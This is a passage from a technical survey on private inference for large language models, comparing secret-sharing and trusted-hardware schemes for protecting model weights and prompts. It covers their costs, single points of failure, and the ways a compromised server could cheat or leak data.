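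Das and colleagues audited 62 systems and found that the largest models run with conventional cryptographic protection have had 13 billion weights since 2024. They project that Sigma's method would take about 115 seconds per token for a model with 70 billion weights. Each token would require 58 gigabytes of messages and 1.4 terabytes of keys. GPUs faster than the A6000 would reduce the time, but private inference at this size requires 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary inference.

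A third party can remove the need for triples. In replicated secret sharing, three parties hold overlapping pieces of the secret and can multiply shared values with little communication. Das and colleagues report that PUMA, which uses this method, took 164 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model on a 20-gigabit network. However, *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) points out that any two of the three parties can reconstruct the secret. With additive sharing, the secret stays safe as long as one party remains uncompromised (*LRD-MPC*, 2026). The three-party method would also need three independent accelerator stacks, which no customer can yet rent.

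These results do not give a reliable ranking of methods. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable. The two GPU studies also used matching hardware on both sides, so they do not measure how much a slower machine on one side would delay inference.

### TEEs as dealers

Two machines can make triples without a dealer by using homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, in which one side receives a chosen value without revealing its choice (*SoK*, 2025). These methods are slow. A TEE can make triples by drawing random numbers and multiplying them.

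*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator design called DFA that puts a small protected module in each server. The two modules establish a shared secret seed and generate their keys from it, so the keys don't have to be sent over the network. For BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights, this design cut the time from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds and the data sent in advance from 17.1 to 0.1 gigabytes. These figures are for a modelled chip that customers cannot buy. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) uses trusted hardware to reduce the number of messages, and reports a 4.86-fold speedup for an image-recognition network.

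The shared seed brings back the single point of failure that secret sharing was meant to remove. Anyone who has the seed can compute *R* and *S*, then add them to *D* and *E*, which each server already has, to get *X* = *D* + *R* and *W* = *E* + *S*. An attacker who broke the module in either server could therefore recover all the weights and prompts. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that "trust is relocated, not removed" in their design, which builds on DFA.

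A safer design would put the dealer on a third machine that never receives *D* or *E*. An attacker would then have to break two of the three machines. But the dealer's hardware must be independent of the hardware in the other two. If the dealer and machine B both relied on AMD's protection, one flaw in that protection could expose every weight.

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) splits the dealer's role among several machines. Its system, Otak, hides both the model and the user's data from two clouds, Amazon's and Microsoft's. Each cloud uses TEEs from three vendors, and these TEEs jointly generate the keys for nonlinear steps, so an attacker who breaks one vendor's TEEs learns none of the keys. Ordinary machines generate the Beaver triples cryptographically. Otak's computing and network costs were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those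 of earlier two-cloud systems.

This is the closest match to a two-vendor service with no single point of failure. But the tests used small networks such as ResNet-32, not language models, and the design assumes that a compromised server still follows the protocol.

### When a broken machine cheats

That assumption is a poor fit for an attacker who has taken over a hardware stack, because someone who breaks a TEE may be able to change its program as well as read its memory.

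Cheating can leak secrets as well as spoil answers. For example, an attacker could add a small error to a hidden number just before the machines check whether it is negative. The answer changes only if the number was close to zero, so an attacker who can see whether the answer changed learns something about the number. An attacker who is also a customer could repeat this with chosen prompts.

Trusted hardware can detect such changes. *CrypTFlow* (2019) has each party compute every message it sends inside trusted hardware. This would tolerate a TEE that leaked data, as long as the TEE still ran the right program. It may not withstand an attack like TEE.fail, which can extract signing keys, because an attacker with the right key could sign false messages.

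Xue and colleagues add authentication tags to the hidden numbers, and their protected modules check the tags before releasing a result. With the tags, the modelled time for BERT-Base is 2.7 times as long as with DFA, and each number takes up 32 bytes instead of eight. The design relies on the modules staying secure and does not cover physical attacks on them.

Cryptography can also detect cheating without trusted hardware. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that does this, and tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than current models.

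### Splitting only the decryption key

An option with much less overhead is to secret-share the key that decrypts the weights and run the model normally. The key servers need only CPU TEEs.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and splits the key into two random-looking pieces.
2. One piece goes to a key server in an Intel confidential virtual machine and the other to a key server in an AMD one, preferably with a different operator.
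3. Each server releases its piece to an accelerator stack only after checking the stack's attestation, and the stack combines the two pieces to decrypt the weights.

For a 256-bit key, the two pieces total 64 bytes each time a machine starts. Serving speed does not change. Because the pieces are so small, the owner can also refresh them often, with a system like the one by Xu and colleagues.

This protects the release of the weights. A thief who copies the encrypted files and breaks one key server, or takes over one cloud administrator's account, cannot decrypt them. But after release, the complete key and weights are inside one stack, and an attacker who breaks that stack gets both.

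| | Key split across two CPU TEEs | Computation split by secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights exposed if one serving stack breaks | All | None, if the dealer holds and the attacker follows the protocol |
| Prompts exposed if one serving stack breaks | Those sent to that stack | None, on the same conditions |
| Ceiling for machines of speed 100 and 40 | 140 requests a second | 20, before wide numbers and messages |
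| Data exchanged | 64 bytes per start | 12 GB per pass for a 7-billion-weight model in Sigma |
| Model size | Any that the stack can run | Up to 13 billion weights in published tests |

Splitting the key also does not help if both servers accept the same false evidence. An attacker with a forged Intel report could get each server to release its piece to the attacker's computer. Each server therefore also needs its own list of approved machines, and the servers need separate administrators so that nobody can change both lists.

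As a compromise, an owner might secret-share only a few valuable layers and run the rest normally. Das and colleagues list one 70-billion-weight system with partial encryption, but they leave it out of their main comparison because its protection is weaker. The machine running the readable layers would have the inputs and outputs of the hidden ones. An attacker on that machine could use this data to solve for a single hidden matrix exactly and to train a replacement for a whole hidden layer.
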